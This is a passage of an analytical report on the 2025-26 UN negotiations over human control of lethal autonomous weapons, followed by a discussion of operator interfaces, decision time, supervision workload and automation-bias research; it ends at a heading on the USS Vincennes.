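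Finland's example, given in a different argument, shows that Pakistan's worry was reasonable. Finland observed that every weapon has a point of no return for its operators, but that a LAWS can still abort the attack after that point through "onboard intelligence and self-control". If the software aborts because it has matched an engineer's rule, such as "turn away if more than two people are within fifty metres", the engineer has exercised indirect control, and it makes little difference which word comes first. But if the software has to work out whether the military gain still justifies the danger to those people, no person has made the legal judgement. The Czech delegate, who supported indirect control, made the same distinction, saying that indirect control must not allow people to transfer legal judgement to another autonomous system.

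Germany thought the content of these paragraphs mattered more than the word order. Norway, New Zealand, Spain and Mexico were also willing to accept the change, but only if other sentences in the package made the human role clear. The chair used the new order when he summarized the adopted report at a meeting the following week. The software that produced the United Nations transcript turned his words into a requirement of "controlling human judgment", a third meaning that no delegation had proposed.

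### Is a judgement made before launch enough?

The other part of the chair's compromise was a new sentence saying that people exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine on the basis of the anticipated effects of the attack" that the use will comply with IHL. He intended this to allow indirect control only where a person had judged the attack lawful. States on both sides of the debate disliked the condition, for opposite reasons.

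The United States accepted that people must make certain judgements in good faith, but denied that the law requires a specific finding of compliance, or that one is always possible. Israel thought the sentence might require a finding for each use, which would contradict the idea of indirect control. It proposed requiring only that the use comply with IHL, however people achieved that. Russia asked who would decide afterwards whether someone had forecast the effects correctly.

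Israel's version would leave the sentence almost empty, because every weapon must already be used lawfully and the dispute is about what people must do to ensure that. Russia's question is fair, but Ukraine pointed to an answer the same afternoon. International criminal courts already judge such forecasts by asking what a reasonable commander would have expected, a standard Ukraine traced to the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

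Other delegations thought the condition demanded too little. New Zealand feared that a state could satisfy it just by making a determination. Pakistan read the word "provided" in its legal sense, so that the requirement is met once the state has made the determination, "whatever capacity it did or did not have" to restrain the system afterwards. Austria rejected any wording that would make a single authorisation before the attack sufficient.

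Norway's delegate was more exact, saying that a determination before activation can be enough but isn't always, because the law of attack includes a duty of constant care that requires people to reassess when circumstances change. This seems right, and it explains why the two camps kept failing to address each other's arguments. An officer who switches on a ship's gun for a ten-minute raid in empty sea can make one judgement that holds until the gun is off, but a commander who sends a Harpy to search a province for nine hours can't rely on a single judgement. The ICRC's limits on area and duration would shorten the period for which the first judgement has to hold, so states that reject strict limits have a greater need for some way to intervene later.

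### The capacity to act on a judgement

Ireland proposed replacing the chair's condition with text that accepted that control need not be constant or direct. However people exercised control, they would have to retain the judgement needed to determine that the weapon's effects will be lawful, and "the capacity to give effect to that judgment". They would have to keep this capacity "throughout the operation of the system". Ireland wanted to prevent a single decision before activation from substituting for human judgement indefinitely, and said that existing military practice already met the standard.

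Singapore objected, using air defence as its example. Missiles may arrive within seconds, when a person is unlikely to have "the cognitive ability or the capacity to intervene meaningfully". A duty to give effect to judgement throughout the operation therefore seemed to Singapore to imply constant human control, which contradicts the notion of autonomy and could not be put into practice by any armed force. Finland and Germany had the same difficulty with the final words and suggested deleting them.

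Norway replied that Singapore had misread the proposal. Norway took it to mean that people must be able to apply a judgement to the system whenever the law requires them to make one. On that reading, nobody has to intervene during the eight seconds of a missile's approach if the law requires no new judgement in that time. Norway offered an amendment that made this clearer by requiring the capacity to act "including where reassessment is required by changing circumstances".

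Norway's amendment greatly weakens the air-defence example, because the crew can judge before the raid and switch the gun off after it. The difficult case is a long flight without a radio link. Circumstances will probably change, and the law may then require someone to reassess the attack when nobody can communicate with the weapon. Singapore's argument does not justify that use. A state that wants to keep such munitions has to argue either that the first judgement was good enough for the whole flight or that the duty to reassess applies only where people can act on it.

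The United States came close to the latter argument. It responded to Ireland's concern about long delays by proposing a measure under which people would, "to the extent feasible", call off, delay or divert an attack, or watch the system and step in. "Feasible" was a natural choice because the law of precautions also uses it, but it is unclear at which moment to judge feasibility. A munition without a link can't feasibly be called back once it is in the air, but it may have been feasible for the buyer to order one with a link. Pakistan touched on the same problem when it distinguished care from capacity, since a commander can take every care and still have no means of stopping what the weapon does.

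France welcomed several of Ireland's phrases, and Brazil, Mexico, Panama and Colombia were ready to work from the proposal. Israel had serious concerns about it, and South Korea wanted more time to understand what it meant to "retain" judgement. On 3 September the chair presented a revised draft that reflected another evening of informal talks on the paragraph. He later said that the adopted report both requires control and human judgement and specifies how people exercise them.

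### Duties or examples?

The December text listed five measures: states should keep LAWS under a responsible chain of command, make sure that users can anticipate and control the effects, stop the systems from significantly changing their own mission parameters, provide a way to deactivate them, and confine them to a defined perimeter and to military objects. By the last week the fifth measure was gone, which the campaign Stop Killer Robots regretted. The chair had also removed verbs such as "should", so the list began with words to the effect that control and judgement "include, inter alia" the following.

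Egypt's delegate said the measures read as a list of options because they lacked a named subject and a verb of obligation. Ireland, Belgium and Bangladesh also wanted the measures to be duties. South Korea, Australia, Canada, Czechia and India regarded them as examples to choose from according to the circumstances, and Israel asked to insert "where appropriate".

The ICRC argued that all the measures are necessary and that making them binding would require little of anyone, because they set no maximum area or duration and already reflect how armed forces use weapons. This is persuasive, but it also implies that the duties would achieve little alone. A state could fulfil a duty to limit the area by naming an entire province. The duty would still help, because a commander would have to set some boundary before launch, which an investigator could later compare with what the weapon did.

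The United States wanted the group to choose between a long list of measures, from which each state would draw as its legal obligations required, and a list of only those that are always necessary. For the second list, it named a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. It wanted stronger wording on the last measure than the chair's draft, which required only that people "can" limit a weapon's effects. It objected that being able to limit them is not enough to satisfy the law.

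Norway praised the chair's opening words as "quite clever" because they made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan was content to keep that wording if the measures couldn't be made mandatory. This ambiguity helps delegates agree on a report, but it would cause trouble in a treaty, because Egypt would read it as forbidding a commander to skip one of the measures, while Israel would read it as allowing that choice.

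The measure on mission parameters led to a more practical argument. Under the drafts from the last week, a LAWS could not substantially modify its parameters unless a person made or authorised the change. India asked what separates a substantial change from a minor one. The chair then used "material" throughout, which he considered less ambiguous (United Nations, 2026, transcript of 3 September). Belgium pointed out that the person authorising the change could be a manufacturer's employee with no part in the operation. Turkey wanted the text to allow for systems that have to defend themselves or finish a mission while an enemy jams their communications. It suggested that a person could authorise the later use of a modified system instead of each modification.

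### The number of engagements

In December, the list of possible limits ended with "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously". The chair deleted these words from his draft in August. He said that the text already mentioned the scale of the operation and that delegations did not agree that a separate reference was needed.

Egypt called the limit one of the few quantifiable and verifiable safeguards in the text. Ireland valued it because it restricted how long a weapon could keep acting on an old judgement. Norway saw it as a very practical way to make a weapon stop and wait for someone to authorise it again. The ICRC, Portugal and Nigeria also asked for it to be restored.

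Czechia replied that a defence against many incoming threats may need a large number of engagements in a very short time, and that the number alone is a poor indication of whether they are lawful. Turkey thought the figure would be hard to fix in advance when several platforms work together. Italy predicted that a limit would lead forces to field more systems.

The Czech objection is a good argument against a low limit for every weapon, but nobody had proposed one. A navy could authorise two hundred engagements against missiles over open sea, while an army allowed a loitering munition only one. Italy's objection is stronger, because if each system may strike three times, a force that wants thirty strikes can launch ten systems without anyone having to reconsider between the first strike and the last. A limit on the whole operation would prevent this. It would also be easier to apply to the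 combined operations that Turkey described, since the commander would set one figure for all the platforms.

### What the report lost, and how Turkey read it

A week after the adoption, Austria told the preparatory meeting that the outcome was "quite below our expectations". It complained that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and that the text had lost important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States among the states that had weakened the text, though it considered the report a sufficient foundation for treaty negotiations.

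| Subject | Text of 18 December 2025 | What happened by adoption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Control and human judgement, in the chair's summary |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular IHL | International law applicable in armed conflict, according to the chair; only IHL, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Making, acquiring and transferring unlawful LAWS | States "shall refrain", with an exception for training and countermeasures | The chair deleted the paragraph on 3 September |
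| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at these stages | References removed, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Knowledge of the weapon | Commanders and operators understand its capabilities and effects | The use and anticipated effects "can be understood", in the chair's summary |

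The two accounts of the applicable law differ in substance. The phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict" comes from the CCW's preamble, and the United States proposed it to avoid a reference to international law in general. Norway took the phrase to include human rights law, so far as it applies in armed conflict. If the chair's summary follows the adopted wording, Human Rights Watch has overstated the loss.

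The chair explained that he left out the paragraph on unlawful weapons because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. He suggested that the paragraph could return in future negotiations. Its removal leaves a gap, since it dealt with manufacturers and exporters whom rules on use don't cover. Dropping design and development from the text weakens it in a similar way, although the chair said that the report contains measures for reducing risk at various stages of a weapon's life.

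Human Rights Watch also regretted the removal of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Reaching Critical Will reported in January 2026 that some participants regretted the absence of several of these terms from the December text. The terms entered a later draft, and on 3 September the chair tried to keep them by adding explanations for states that did not accept them as legal terms. In the same revision he weakened the requirement of understanding, because he thought understanding was difficult to ensure. An engineer can show that a weapon's effects can be understood by testing it and writing a manual, but someone has to examine a particular commander to find out whether that commander understands them.

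Turkey stated its interpretation of the report shortly before the adoption. Its delegate said that the report creates no new legal obligations and that the word "must", wherever it appears, reflects duties that each state already has under the treaties it has joined. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out the rules of attack in detail. The delegate added that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control at every phase. Turkey understands the measure on mission parameters as allowing a system to act within parameters that a person has authorised beforehand, including to protect itself and to navigate.

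The statement does not bind anyone else, but it shows how much the consensus left unresolved. Human Rights Watch welcomed a report affirming that lawful use requires human control and judgement. Turkey accepted the same report as a technical reference and repeated that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

### The Review Conference and the questions of fact

The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. By then 76 states supported negotiations on a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. A majority can't impose a mandate under the consensus rule. Austria wanted the conference to open negotiations and warned that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing. Russia hoped for a mandate that every member could accept.

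In November 2026 the conference gave the group two years to develop an instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding, so delegates can continue drafting without first agreeing on that. Jurist described the decision as falling short of a treaty mandate.

Several of the disputes over wording depend on facts that drafting can't settle. Singapore assumed that a person has no time to intervene against an incoming missile, and Ireland assumed that over longer operations people can keep a real capacity to act. Both claims depend on how many seconds an operator has, what the screen shows and what the controls allow.

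Norway's proposal that a weapon should stop for a new authorisation protects civilians only if the operator notices when the machine is wrong. If operators nearly always accept the software's recommendations, ten authorisations may protect civilians little more than one would. Nigeria and Bangladesh raised this concern when they asked for wording that excludes merely "nominal" or "procedural" human involvement.

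Turkey's combined operations and Finland's self-aborting weapon raise the question of what happens when one machine acts on another's output. The people who set each system's parameters may judge that system correctly on its own but fail to foresee what the systems will do together.

Under the characterisation, a weapon that can't engage without an operator's consent is not a LAWS, because a person intervenes in the task. This is true even if software found the target and the operator took a few seconds to agree. Whether such a weapon is under better human control than a LAWS with tight limits depends on what operators do in those seconds, and current wars provide some evidence of what they do.

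## What an operator must see and be able to do in the time available

To meet a requirement for human control, engineers build an interface, made up of a screen, controls and a radio link, that lets an operator see what a weapon is doing and change it. If the screen doesn't show a parked ambulance, or the abort command arrives a second after impact, the operator has no control over that attack, even if the rules require it.

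*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, takes three requirements from robotics. People have to be able to observe the system's status, predict its behaviour and direct what it does. Live video without controls meets only the first requirement, and an abort button on a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict meets only the third.

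### What the screen has to show

Suppose a munition with a camera and a radio link is circling over a road. Its software marks a truck as a missile launcher, and an operator has to decide whether to let it attack.

The operator needs to see the truck and its surroundings. A radar symbol labelled "launcher" shows the software's conclusion but not the evidence for it, while video lets a person notice that the truck is outside a clinic. Boulanin and colleagues recommend interfaces that help operators understand the wider situation and let them concentrate on their main task instead of steering. Reconnaissance drone operators in studies that Puscas cites likewise wanted to "fly the camera", pointing it wherever the mission required, and leave flying the aircraft to the autopilot.

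The operator also needs to know why the software matched the truck to its target profile. If the software follows fixed rules, the screen can list the conditions that the truck met, such as its length and heat. An image classifier has no such list, but a common technique called LIME can estimate how much each feature contributed by making small changes to the input and recording how the output changes. It might show that a long tube on the truck's back mattered most, and the operator could then check whether the tube was a launch rail or a drainpipe.

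Puscas notes that LIME is sometimes unreliable, and that explanations can lead people to accept a result they should have checked and, in intense combat, add to their workload. She distinguishes explanations after the event from displays that show in real time what the system is doing. A full account of the match is therefore most useful in training and debriefing, while an operator during an attack may have time to read only one or two features.

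Uncertainty is hard to display usefully. Boulanin and colleagues suggest showing the estimated accuracy of the information, perhaps with colours, and Puscas cites research in which people performed better when they knew how uncertain a system was. But she doubts the value of a message such as "87% probability that X is a legitimate target". The operator can't tell whether 87 per cent is enough, or what the other 13 per cent consists of.

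The number can also be wrong for the place where the weapon is flying. Suppose engineers calibrated the software on pictures in which half the trucks were launchers, and 87 of every 100 trucks with this score were launchers. The odds were 87 to 13, or about 6.7 to 1. If only one truck in ten on this road is a launcher, the odds fall to 6.7 to 9, a probability of about 43 per cent, but the screen would still show 87. Even a correct figure would measure only how likely the truck is to be a launcher, and an attack can be unlawful because of who is standing next to it. Naming the most likely alternative, such as a fire engine, might help the operator more than the number, because the operator could then look for a ladder.

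The screen must also show the weapon's mode. Puscas describes early research on automated cars in which crashes happened because drivers thought the car was more automated than it was. With a weapon, the more dangerous mistake is to think it is less automated than it is. An operator who believes the munition needs approval to attack may spend a minute studying the truck while the munition, in its automatic mode, begins its dive.

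Finally, the operator needs to know what the weapon will do next and when, for example that it will dive in 40 seconds and can be aborted for the first 35. Trends matter as much as single readings. In 1988 a poorly designed display misled the crew of the warship USS Vincennes into thinking an Iranian airliner was descending towards them, and they shot it down. Some designers also want the software to display a message such as "I need input" when it can't handle a case. This saves the operator's attention, but it doesn't help when the software makes a mistake with high confidence.

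### Refusing, pausing and aborting

An operator who doubts that the truck is a launcher needs to be able to refuse the attack, and the system should apply that refusal to the truck until somebody lifts it. If the software does not store the refusal and marks the same truck again 20 seconds later, the operator has to refuse again, and failing to do so once is enough for an attack.

A pause gives the operator time to look again. A circling munition can usually wait if it has enough fuel, but an interceptor chasing a missile can't.

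Whether an operator can abort an attack that has already begun depends on the delay in the link. Boulanin and colleagues write that the time between a user's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes. Suppose the picture takes one second to reach the operator, the operator takes three seconds to react, and the command takes one second to travel back. A munition diving at 100 metres per second covers 500 metres in those five seconds, and it still has to turn away. Anything the camera first captures in the last 500 metres will therefore reach the operator too late to abort the attack. The operator's last chance to abort always comes some distance before the target, although the manufacturer of Mini Harpy advertises control "up to the last moment".

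### Fifty seconds to impact

The time available for a human decision is whatever the machines leave over. Take an invented case in which a missile flies towards a ship at 300 metres per second and the ship's radar detects it 15 kilometres away. The radar needs 10 seconds to establish a track, and the interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach the missile:

time for a person = distance ÷ speed − tracking − interception = 15,000 ÷ 300 − 10 − 15 = 25 seconds

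| Raid | Time to impact | Left for a person | Per missile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One missile at 300 m/s, detected at 15 km | 50 s | 25 s | 25 s |
| Ten such missiles at once | 50 s | 25 s | 2.5 s |
| One missile at 300 m/s, detected at 10 km | 33 s | 8 s | 8 s |
| One missile at 600 m/s, detected at 15 km | 25 s | 0 s | 0 s |

Doubling the missile's speed halves the time to impact and leaves the operator no time to act, because the radar and the interceptor still need 25 seconds. To give the operator 25 seconds against the faster missile, the radar would have to detect it at 30 kilometres. If the crew want a safety margin and aim to destroy the slower missile at least 3 kilometres from the ship, the operator has 10 seconds less.

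In practice, operators can have even less time. Puscas writes that the American crews of Patriot, a ground-based air-defence system, had 10 seconds to veto an engagement during the Iraq war. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) give a figure of about 15 seconds in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*.

The 2.5 seconds per missile is an average, and no operator would divide the time that evenly. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, point out that people solve complex problems one at a time, so other problems have to wait. If it takes 10 seconds to examine one object properly, the operator can examine two of the ten before time runs out, leaving eight unexamined.

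If nine of the objects are fast and low and the tenth is slow and high, a better interface can group the nine and put the tenth at the top, so that the operator can spend most of the 25 seconds on the object that might be a helicopter. The crew can also make much of the judgement before the raid by checking which friendly and civilian aircraft should be in the area. The operator then only has to look for a reason to make an exception. Both methods save time by making the operator rely on the software's grouping or the accuracy of the earlier check.

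### Approval by default or veto by default

Engineers call the approval arrangement (a person in the loop) "management by consent" and the veto arrangement (a person on the loop) "management by exception". The two give the same result whenever the operator has time to look and decide, but if the operator does nothing, the system acts only under management by exception.

| Situation | Approval required | Veto possible |
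| --- | --- | --- |
| The operator looks and agrees | Attack | Attack |
| The operator looks and refuses | No attack | No attack |
| The operator is busy with another target | No attack | Attack |
| The operator can't decide in time | No attack | Attack |
| The radio link fails | No attack | Attack, unless engineers have added a rule against it |

In the raid of ten, requiring approval leaves eight objects unengaged, and the ship may sink, while the veto design engages those eight without anyone having examined them. The choice depends on which mistake is worse. Over open sea, with the airspace checked beforehand, letting a missile through is probably worse. Approval should be the default for the munition above the road, because missing a truck matters little when the force can look for it again tomorrow, while an unexamined attack may kill the people outside the clinic.

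Experiments have given mixed results on whether operators do better when they must approve a machine's actions or when they can veto them. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite work by Ruff and others in which people controlling up to four simulated drones performed better and were more aware of the situation with approval than with a veto. They also cite studies in which performance under approval fell sharply as the workload grew, since every action needs a decision. Earlier research found that operators can do better with veto designs when scheduling and carrying out high-level tasks. But Cummings, Bruni and colleagues consider these designs dangerous in command and control, where the situation is highly uncertain and operators may stop checking what the machine proposes.

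Approval can also become an empty formality. Boulanin and colleagues warn that if people merely rubber-stamp the machine's calculation, the weapon is in effect an autonomous one "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. An engineer could make it harder to approve a target without looking, for instance by requiring the operator to mark it on the picture. If marking took two seconds, the delay would matter little above the road, but it would use up most of the 2.5 seconds in the raid.

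### How many machines can one person supervise?

A formula from robotics estimates how many machines one person can operate:

number of machines = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long a person needs to restore that performance. If each munition can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one operator can handle five munitions, because the operator can attend to four others while the first flies alone.

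Olsen and Goodrich introduced the measure, which they called "fan-out", in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). They illustrated it with a simple robot that drives in one direction until a rock or tree stops it. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, by Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), presented the result as an upper limit for identical robots that work independently of one another.

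Each of the five munitions needs 15 seconds of the operator's time in every 75, so together they would keep the operator busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Four munitions would take up 80 per cent of the operator's time and three would take up 60, so a cautious planner would assign three.

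The formula also assumes that no machine ever has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time to the interaction time:

number of machines = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 15 seconds of waiting, the number of munitions one operator can handle falls from five to 60 ÷ 30 + 1 = 3. A machine may wait because the operator is helping another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people each supervise four simulated drones in attacks on air defences. Three people worked with a table of times, three with a graphic timeline, and three with a timeline on which the computer also recommended changes. For the remaining three, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

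When the measured waits were included, the number of drones one person could control fell by 36 to 67 per cent. It fell by 36 per cent in the veto design, even though the computer carried out the attacks. Problems the operator hadn't noticed caused 63 per cent of the waiting in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one. The timeline with recommendations worked badly under pressure because its users focused on smoothing out busy periods predicted by the computer and overlooked drones that needed immediate attention. Three people per design are too few to rank the designs, but the result gives reason to doubt that more advice always helps.

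Switching attention takes time too, and a machine's performance can keep falling while the operator works out what is happening to it. In a mixed group, one demanding machine can make the whole group unmanageable. Under Crandall and colleagues' test, an operator can manage a group only if each robot can be left alone long enough for the operator to deal with the rest. If one of the five munitions can fly alone for only 30 seconds, the group fails the test, because the operator needs 60 seconds to deal with the other four.

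Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Fan-Out Revisited*, that neglect time mixes how long a robot can manage alone with how long a person thinks it can. Operators check a munition too early if they don't trust it and too late if they trust it too much. The larger the gap between a robot's ability and what the operator believes it can do, the further the number of robots the operator can control falls below the theoretical number. In their study, the two most common versions of the formula both overestimated this number.

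*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found the opposite. In its mathematical analysis and simulations, the maximum team size always equalled or exceeded fan-out. Variation in the times and serving the robots in a better order can make room for extra robots. The two results are compatible if the first describes what people achieve and the second what a good schedule would allow, though a schedule can't help an operator who has misjudged the machines.

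Even an operator with a low average workload may be needed by several weapons at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots to handle objects, estimates that one person looking after ten of them would be busy between 8.5 and 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task, but notes that these averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times". Suppose each of ten munitions needs help 3 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Two or more will then need help at once for about two minutes in every hour. In combat their needs won't be independent, because an enemy attack or a sudden rainstorm can affect all ten together. A munition that is already diving also can't stop and wait for the operator, as a laboratory robot can.

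Designers can raise the number of machines per operator by letting one command go to many machines, which *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes as a way to reduce the interaction time for each robot. If a 15-second command directs ten munitions, each takes 1.5 seconds of the operator's time, and the formula gives 60 ÷ 1.5 + 1 = 41 machines. But fan-out measures only whether a person can keep the machines working, not whether the person can judge their attacks. If the operator also has to spend 10 seconds examining the surroundings of each munition's target, the number falls to about six.

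Murphy and Burke's formula for staffing robots safely would assign eleven people to five munitions with one payload each, while fan-out would assign one. For a weapon, asking how many people safety requires is closer to the right question.

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared earlier experiments and found that one person could control four or five vehicles when the machines needed approval for mission decisions, and eight to twelve when the operator instead had a veto over navigation or mission decisions. Automating the flying may have mattered more than removing the approval, so a force may not have to give up approval to control larger groups. The highest figure, twelve Tomahawk missiles, came from a study that they classed as requiring approval for mission decisions, and its missiles flew and navigated entirely by themselves. The comparison is rough, because they assigned the levels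 of automation afterwards to studies with other aims. They also cite an experiment with armed drones in which the best number was between two and four, and performance dropped significantly beyond about five.

### When the radio link fails

All of this assumes that the operator can reach the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues note that an enemy can jam the link, which prevents both approval and veto. If the munition above the road needs approval, it will then attack nothing. Under a veto design, it continues without supervision, because it receives no veto whether the operator is cut off or doesn't object.

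Engineers can prevent this by making the weapon's permission to attack expire. The operator's station sends a regular signal, and the munition breaks off its attack if the signal stops for a set time. If that time is 10 seconds, the munition will still complete an 8-second dive that began just as the link failed. A limit of one second would prevent that, but it would also cancel attacks whenever a hill briefly blocked the signal.

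Somebody also has to decide before launch what the munition does if it loses contact with its operator. Boulanin and colleagues list stopping, returning to a specific area and self-destruction as possible fail-safe responses. The munition may not have enough fuel to return, and self-destruction is dangerous above a town. All three responses also let an enemy defeat the munition with a jammer, which gives militaries a strong reason to let it continue alone.

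A force can set different rules for a lost link at different stages of the flight. On the way to the target area, with its warhead unarmed, the munition could fly on without a link. Once it is armed and searching, losing the link could end its permission to attack. If the commander wants it to attack anyway, only the limits set before launch still constrain the attack.

The screen must show when the link has failed. A frozen picture of an empty road looks the same as a live one, so the screen needs to show how old each image is. The controls should also distinguish an abort command that the operator has sent from one that the munition has received.

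### What would make an interface "understandable"?

The American directive on autonomous weapons requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand. In 2019, the UN expert group listed "readily understandable human-machine interfaces and controls" among possible ways to reduce risk. Puscas warns that designers may take such phrases as a call for simplicity. Many specialists she cites believe that a simple display only hides a system's complexity from the people who have to deal with it.

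The international standard that Puscas quotes is more exact, defining usability as how well "specified users" can achieve "specified goals" in a "specified context". Until someone specifies the users, goals and context, no test can show that a system isn't "understandable". A screen that is clear to an engineer with one target and five minutes may be useless to a tired sailor with ten targets and 25 seconds.

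A testable requirement for the warship would name the task, the operator, the workload and the time. For example, a qualified operator in the fourth hour of a watch, with ten objects on the screen, must find the one friendly helicopter and stop the gun from engaging it within 10 seconds. Testers would put the helicopter in a different place each time, and include runs without one so that operators couldn't pass by stopping an engagement every time. If operators succeeded in all of 60 runs with a helicopter, the same arithmetic as for a weapon's mistakes would put their failure rate below about 5 per cent. That result would hold only for these conditions, so the testers would have to start again if the navy put thirty objects on the screen or cut the time to 5 seconds.

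## Whether human supervisors catch the machine's mistakes

An operator with a clear screen and enough time can catch a machine's mistake, but doesn't always do so. Every view of human control relies on operators to some extent. Those who want a person to approve each attack assume that person will sometimes refuse, and for good reasons. Even the ICRC, which relies mainly on limits set before launch, wants supervision wherever it is feasible.

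### Four ways that supervision fails

Take the operator whose munition circles above a road while its software marks trucks as missile launchers.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. An operator might glance at a truck labelled "launcher" and approve the attack, when a longer look would have revealed a drainpipe on the roof. Psychologists call this an error of commission, because the operator acts on incorrect output. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, for example by disregarding an ambulance that the software hasn't flagged.

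Loss of vigilance is a failure of attention. An operator whose mind wanders after six quiet hours can miss an ambulance crossing the screen, even without particularly trusting the software. Shorter watches may help a tired operator, but they do little for an alert one who believes the software's label.

Under-trust, or algorithm aversion, is the opposite of automation bias. The operator rejects sound advice, perhaps because the software made an earlier mistake. This can also kill people, for example if the operator ignores a warning that a targeted truck belongs to an aid agency.

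Loss of skill affects even attentive, suspicious operators. If software has classified trucks for them for two years, they may study an image carefully and still be unable to tell a launch rail from a drainpipe, because they have not had the practice they need when the software fails.

### Choosing missiles on a computer's advice

The US Navy planned a version of its Tomahawk cruise missile that a controller could redirect in flight, and the designers had to decide whether the computer should recommend which missile to send to a new target. Cummings and Guerlain tested this in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* with 64 engineering undergraduates. The students trained for 90 minutes, passed a quiz and then chose missiles from a printed table, once with ranked recommendations and once without. Half of them were briefed on intelligence that the computer's formula couldn't take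 into account and that made its recommendation wrong.

The recommendations made the students significantly faster but not significantly more accurate overall. Students who received wrong advice made significantly more mistakes than those who received right advice (p = .024). Cummings and Guerlain also cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which accurate advice helped pilots deal with ice in flight, but pilots with wrong advice did worse than pilots with none. For the Tomahawk, the designers decided that software would find every missile that could reach the target and the controller would choose among them without a recommendation.

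Time pressure makes people turn to software more often. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues gave 16 people, mostly students, five minutes to pair missiles with missions, either by hand or with an automatic matching tool. In one version, new orders reversed the priorities with 90 seconds left, and the odds of using the tool were about twice as high. With so few people, though, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.4.

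Using the tool more wasn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers had told participants that it would produce a valid but probably imperfect plan, which is worth having with 90 seconds left. Some participants refused to use it because they didn't know the algorithm and thought they could do better, and they seemed to suffer most when the orders changed. The participant who did best under pressure accepted the tool's plan and then reassigned two missiles.

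### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, showed pictures of aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

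Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI changed their answer 20 per cent of the time after hearing from the AI. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with some background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. They conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the software. But changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, so these rates don't show how well people judged. A more informative result is that, among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake, rather than creating one, rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased.

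In May 2025 the same team and a colleague gave the test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were also young and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could see enough to check the advice, cadets followed the AI to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

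Both groups apparently rejected correct advice far more often, in 44 to 45 per cent of trials. This figure probably exaggerates their distrust, because it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Four of the nine versions of each round involved AI advice, so 236 cadets doing five easier rounds should have produced about 524 trials with advice (236 × 5 × 4/9), and the researchers counted 516. The AI should have agreed with the cadet in about half of those. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and changed nothing would then count as having rejected its advice.

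The civilians were also much worse at the task. They got 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, while the cadets got 77 per cent. People who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to a machine's. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill probably doesn't explain all of it. But the experiment can't show that military training made the difference, because the cadets also knew more about AI and took the test three years later.

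### What volunteers can show about soldiers

Experiments like these give fairly clear evidence that wrong advice causes students to make more mistakes, because chance decides who receives it. They are much less reliable for estimating how often a soldier will make the same mistake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the tasks. All four that found no bias used experts on a task from their own work, and three studies that did find bias in similar experts found much weaker evidence of it.

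This suggests that soldiers would do better than students, but other differences could make them do worse. In the aircraft experiments, participants committed to an answer before they heard the advice, and about half of the advice was wrong. A weapon's crew often sees the machine's classification first, and a good machine may go for weeks without a mistake. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish, too short to produce the boredom of a night watch. They also worked alone, without a commander who had told them to trust the system. Kahn and colleagues accept that such orders could cause failures even if no individual operator were biased.

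Experience does not guarantee effective supervision either. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues found that experienced naval officers periodically lost track of the situation in demanding simulations, and that their existing displays did not support them well. Official accident inquiries provide evidence about real crews in combat, but they cover only cases where supervision failed.

### The Vincennes: people misread the data

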